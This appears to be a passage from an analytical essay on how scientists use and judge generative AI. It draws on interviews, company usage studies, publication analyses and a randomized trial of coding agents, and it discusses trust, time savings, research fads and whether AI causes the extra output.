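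Job losses could eventually lead to a loss of skills, because scientists train in junior posts. One respondent to *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering* (2026), a survey of researchers in that field, expected to need less help from students, since teaching them to direct and inspect AI would take longer than doing the work alone. Only a handful of respondents raised such concerns. But if many senior scientists relied less on students, fewer students would get the training they need to become the kind of experts Morris's interviewees considered irreplaceable.

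### What would earn their trust

When Morris asked about trust, more interviewees wanted citations than anything else, preferably to the exact passage that supports a claim. They also wanted citations for recommended methods and experiments. A precise citation lets a scientist check a fact quickly, but it cannot show that a proposed experiment is good.

Several scientists wanted the AI to state how confident it was. The biochemist had asked Galactica about common proteins and was disturbed that it gave entirely invented answers with no sign of doubt. The hardware specialist wanted the AI to warn him when he should get a second opinion, as a human colleague might. Statements of confidence are useful only if they are accurate, meaning that about 90% of the answers a model gives with 90% confidence should be right. Checking this requires a record of the model's past answers.

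The immunologist wanted to see a track record, and he expected to begin by "gutchecking every single thing". The physicist who designs quantum algorithms said he did not fully trust many of his colleagues either, because almost anyone's intuition is sometimes wrong. Even if an AI gets 100 independent predictions right, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3% at the 95% confidence level. A record can also go out of date when conditions change, as the climate scientist feared would happen with weather.

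The quantum chemist proposed giving experts and an AI the same tasks and comparing their success. The immunologist would test whether an AI could improve on an experiment he had designed. The hydrologist might be satisfied if it outperformed existing physical simulations. These standards suit different jobs, since a simulation is a clear benchmark for predicting river flow but not for choosing a research question.

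The economist's wish for explanations is partly compatible with the geophysicist's acceptance of opaque but accurate models, because they had different cases in mind. The economist was thinking of an AI that suggests something unlikely. There may be few similar predictions to judge such a suggestion by, so the reasons for it matter more. The geophysicist argued that the best model of some physical systems might be too complex for anyone to understand, and he cared more about whether a tool was useful than about trust as such.

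His position is strongest where predictions are frequent and easy to check. It is weaker for the large earthquakes he studies, because those forecasts take so long to verify. An explanation could help there, but a language model can invent a plausible reason just as it can invent a reference. The explanation is useful if it contains claims scientists can test separately.

The bioinformatician set the most demanding standard, a formal clinical trial like those for other medical technologies. The tutoring trials show the value of this standard, since teachers' enthusiasm alone could not have established a gain in test scores. But AI systems change faster than trials usually run. Google updated Gemini during the Sierra Leone trial, so the pupils finished with a different model from the one they started with.

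## What surveys, usage records and publication counts show

In early 2023, Morris could only ask scientists what they expected from generative AI. By the end of 2026, researchers could also use records of what scientists asked AI systems to do and count the papers they posted. Scientists now use AI for much of what her interviewees wanted, especially writing, coding and data analysis. There is much weaker evidence that this has sped up science as a whole.

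### Interviews outside Alphabet

For *Generative AI Uses and Risks for Knowledge Workers in a Science Organization* (2025), Wagman, Dearing and Chetty surveyed 66 employees of Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, in spring 2024 and interviewed 22 of them. About half the respondents worked in operations, such as finance or building safety, rather than science. The laboratory had recently given its staff a private chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

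Most respondents had tried generative AI, but few used it consistently. They mainly used it for code and structured text they could check, and hoped it would one day draw insights from large collections of documents. Like Morris's interviewees, they worried about hallucinations, academic publishing and jobs. They also worried about data security, which the researchers had asked about directly.

Wagman and colleagues took the survey's list of 15 tasks from Morris's paper, so the agreement about useful tasks is not fully independent. Some employees also imagined AI systems that would do complex work mostly on their own, while most of Morris's interviewees described assistants.

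Solyst, Ko and Shapiro interviewed 17 scholars from 15 disciplines at their own university for *Visions of Disciplinary and Education Futures with Generative AI*. Some scholars resisted AI, some accepted it as a practical tool, and some expected it to transform their discipline for better or worse. Some held several of these views at once, and a scholar's discipline did not clearly predict their views. The scholars also said they had little time to experiment with AI, partly because it had made teaching harder. The aerospace engineer had made a similar complaint to Morris about overworked faculty.

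Nearly all of Morris's interviewees saw AI as a tool, but in this group that was only one of several views. However, the group included just one natural scientist, a chemist, and the researchers had looked for people already active in discussions about AI, so this study, like Morris's, can't show what scientists in general think.

### What scientists ask AI to do

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a study of scientists' AI use in autumn 2026. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, analysed about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half the scientists used AI every day. They used language models for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts, and specialised models for tasks such as predicting protein structures. This supports Morris's remark that some of what her interviewees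 wanted did not need generative AI.

OpenAI's study *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed messages from 1,819 academic scientists in a programme that gives researchers free access to ChatGPT. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), the scientists sent 580,186 scientific messages between 20 August and 22 September. Reading and learning made up 27.7% of the average scientist's messages, and writing and communication 26.9%. Only 0.4% of requests were for AI to do a whole piece of research by itself.

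The last figure fits the main result of Morris's interviews, since these scientists overwhelmingly used AI as an assistant. But it measures what they asked for, not what the models could have done. In the month after the study period, companies' models refuted a famous hypothesis in computer science.

The records fit her interviewees' views on research ideas less well. Most interviewees expected people to keep coming up with ideas, yet 68% of the scientists in OpenAI's study used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas. *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, breaks down the messages about ideas. In most of them, the scientist supplied the starting point, either an existing idea to improve (about 36%) or a specific problem to work on (35%). In 23%, the scientist asked ChatGPT to propose the research question.

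Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions with Claude in August and September. Some took place in the ordinary Claude apps and others in Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. The company compared the share of sessions for each kind of task with an estimate of how researchers divide their research time:

| Task | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
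|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Anthropic also surveyed 528 scientists, mostly active AI users in the life and health sciences. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reported that they ranked ideas first and data gathering second in importance to research results. Scientists thus used Claude relatively little for the work they considered most important. One reason is that gathering data often means physical work. Morris's interviewees had hoped for help with data above all, but much of the work they described was cleaning and combining existing files, which is easier for a language model than taking a measurement.

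### Why the rankings differ

Reading and writing ranked first among scientists' uses of ChatGPT in OpenAI's data, while data analysis ranked first among their uses of Claude in Anthropic's. The two companies counted different things, so these rankings don't show that scientists who use ChatGPT do different science from those who use Claude.

OpenAI calculated each scientist's mix of messages and then averaged the mixes, so a person who sent ten messages counted as much as one who sent a thousand. Anthropic counted sessions, which gives heavy users more weight. Its sample also included many sessions with Claude Code, a tool made for programming. Computer scientists are about 4% of the world's researchers but accounted for nearly a third of the Claude Code sessions, according to the Korean developer forum post *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (박, 2026).

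The figures for ideas look especially far apart, at 68% for OpenAI and 4.2% or less for Anthropic, but OpenAI's is a share of people and Anthropic's is a share of sessions. To count toward OpenAI's figure, a scientist needed only three messages about ideas, less than 1% of the about 319 messages that the average scientist in the study sent. Anthropic's sessions each got a single label, so an idea that came up during data analysis would probably have counted as data analysis.

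Both companies used AI to sort the records, which protected the scientists' privacy but introduced errors. Anthropic tested its classifier on 5,000 artificial transcripts with known answers. It chose the right field 83% of the time and the right task 69% of the time. Its accuracy on tasks fell to 64% when the researchers left out transcripts that contained the wording of the label. The broad categories in the table should be more reliable, since many mistakes will confuse labels within the same category. OpenAI's researchers saw only the labels, not the messages, so they could not check the sorting by hand.

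The companies also had an interest in the results. Anthropic acknowledged in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that AI companies' published analyses "often answer the lab's questions" instead of those of outside researchers. It let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude's usage data, although its staff still collected the data. The companies did publish some unflattering findings. In OpenAI's survey, scientists' most common complaint, mentioned by 45.4%, was the time they spent checking and correcting answers. The respondents had applied for free access, so this complaint is more persuasive than praise from them would be.

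### How much time AI saves

The scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. OpenAI surveyed 251 scientists in its programme, who estimated that the same work at the same quality would take 1.9 times as long without AI.

The two figures are compatible, although the second seems much larger. If an hour of work with AI would otherwise take 1.9 hours, it saves 0.9 hours, so a scientist would save seven hours a week by doing about eight hours of such work.

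Both figures depend on people's estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubted OpenAI's result for this reason, saying that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse. His comment appears in 许 (2026), *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, a Chinese report on the study.

OpenAI also asked its respondents to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI. About 98% expected it to come sooner with AI, and 72% expected it at least three years sooner. These are forecasts, like the ones Morris collected, but from a larger group with more experience of AI. They do not show that any discovery has come sooner.

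Even if the estimates for individual tasks are accurate, research as a whole speeds up by less. If a task takes a share *s* of the total time and becomes *k* times as fast, the whole project takes 1 − *s* + *s*/*k* of its former time. For example, if coding takes half the time and becomes 1.35 times as fast, roughly the speech scientist's guess, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/1.35 of its former time, or about 13% less.

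The same formula works for larger gains:

| What speeds up | Share of the work | Speed-up | Reduction in total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, by the speech scientist's guess | 50% | 1.35 times | 13% |
| Coding, by the estimate in OpenAI's survey | 50% | 2.83 times | 32% |
| Coding, if it took no time at all | 50% | No limit | 50% |
| Everything except data gathering, if it took no time at all | 71.4% | No limit | 71.4% |

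The last row uses Anthropic's estimate that data gathering takes 28.6% of research time. If AI did everything else instantly and data gathering took as long as before, research would become only about 3.5 times as fast. The limit is higher in fields with little physical work. In a scenario that Anthropic presented as an assumption, not a forecast, output in statistics and computer science rose 15- or 16-fold once AI had automated every non-physical step.

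Google's survey offers some evidence that the slow steps are already holding research back. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. They also spent substantial time verifying AI output. Morris's interviewees wanted advice on which experiments to run, and that advice may be more valuable now than in 2023, because a longer list of hypotheses is useful only if scientists can choose well among them.

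The same scientists reported more insights from other fields, as several of Morris's interviewees had hoped. But they also reported a shift towards safer questions, which is closer to the warning from the physicist she interviewed that AI might exaggerate research fads.

### Fads

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, looked for a similar effect in 41.3 million natural science papers published between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to identify from titles and abstracts which papers used AI. Most of the AI in these papers was older machine learning, such as image classifiers, rather than language models. Results for the most recent years point the same way, but the researchers call them preliminary.

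Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. They also became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. To measure the range of topics, the researchers represented each paper as a point in a space where similar papers lie close together, then measured how widely samples of papers were spread. The spread was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. The availability of data explained why AI papers clustered where they did, while popularity and funding did not.

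This fits the fluid dynamicist's prediction that scientists would choose whatever problems the tools made easy. It does not show that science as a whole has narrowed by 4.63%, because AI papers were only 0.75% of the total and could cover a narrower range of topics without stopping anyone from studying the rest. Papers that share a method also tend to share vocabulary, which may make their subjects look more alike than they are.

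The study also offers some support for the worry about junior posts. Teams that used AI had an average of 1.99 junior scientists, 31% fewer than the 2.89 in other teams, but only 11% fewer established scientists. This doesn't necessarily mean that AI replaced anyone, because computational projects may need fewer people.

### More papers, and harder ones to judge

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints (papers that scientists post online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They compared abstracts from before ChatGPT with GPT-3.5's rewrites of them to find words that suggest a language model's help. They counted an author as a user of language models from the first paper with those signs, and compared the author's later output with that of similar scientists whose papers showed none.

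Output among users rose by 36.2% on arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science, by 52.9% on the biology server bioRxiv, and by 59.8% on the social science server SSRN. The gains were larger for scientists who probably spoke English as a second language. Those with Asian names at Asian institutions posted between 43.0% and 89.3% more papers, depending on the server, compared with 23.7% to 46.2% more for those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. The fluid dynamicist would have expected this difference, although names and institutional addresses are only a rough guide to a person's first language.

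Polished writing became a worse guide to quality. Among papers without signs of AI help, more complex writing went with a higher chance of later publication in a journal or conference, but among papers with such signs it went with a lower chance. Reviewers' scores for papers submitted to a large machine learning conference followed the same pattern.

The study's findings are more encouraging on whether AI steers everyone to the same work. After Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books at a 26.3% higher rate than people who came through Google. They also opened somewhat newer papers with fewer citations. Authors who used language models likewise cited slightly newer and less-cited work. These findings conflict with later tests of AI recommendations, which found a bias towards prestigious papers, possibly because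 a search tool that retrieves documents works differently from a model that chooses among papers it has been given.

Like the sociologist of science, Kusumegi and colleagues feared a flood of weak papers. They warned that convincing but unimportant work could bury good ideas and waste reviewers' time. They also warned that editors who can no longer judge papers by their writing might rely more on authors' reputations and institutions, which would hurt the scientists who gain most from help with English.

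Their data end in June 2024, so they cannot show whether such a flood has occurred since. Paper counts also do not measure how much researchers have discovered.

### Does AI cause the extra output?

Most of these studies compare scientists who chose to use AI with scientists who did not, and the two groups may have differed from the start. Ambitious scientists, for example, may both adopt new tools early and publish more. Kusumegi and colleagues state that they "do not provide causal identification". Their method also identifies AI users only when they post papers, so a scientist's apparent adoption date will tend to fall in a productive period.

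The Bing comparison is stronger evidence of cause and effect because Microsoft, not the readers, decided when the chatbot arrived. It is still valid only if the two search engines' users would otherwise have followed similar trends. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), OpenAI said it would allocate the first 10,000 places in its programme by lottery, which gave it an opportunity for a better test. Comparing winners with losers would remove most of the self-selection problem, but Liao and colleagues analysed only people in the programme.

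Anthropic's initial survey, *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), covered 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. The 20% who regularly used coding agents had posted about 75% more working papers in the previous six months than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage, but they had not submitted more papers to journals.

The company then gave two months of free access to Claude Code to 400 researchers, picked at random from volunteers who had not yet adopted coding agents. *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that six months into the trial, these researchers had started 14% more empirical studies than a control group but had not posted or submitted more papers. Because access was assigned at random, this is the only one of these studies that can directly support a claim about AI's effect on scientists' output. The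 lack of extra papers is also more credible because the company that sells the tool reported it.

The contrast with the 75% gap suggests that much of that gap came from who adopted coding agents, but the trial is not conclusive. Free access changed behaviour only modestly. For instance, 42% of those who received it used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. Because the difference in use was so small, even a large benefit to each user would be hard to detect in the group's average output. Six months is also a short time to start, finish and write up a project.
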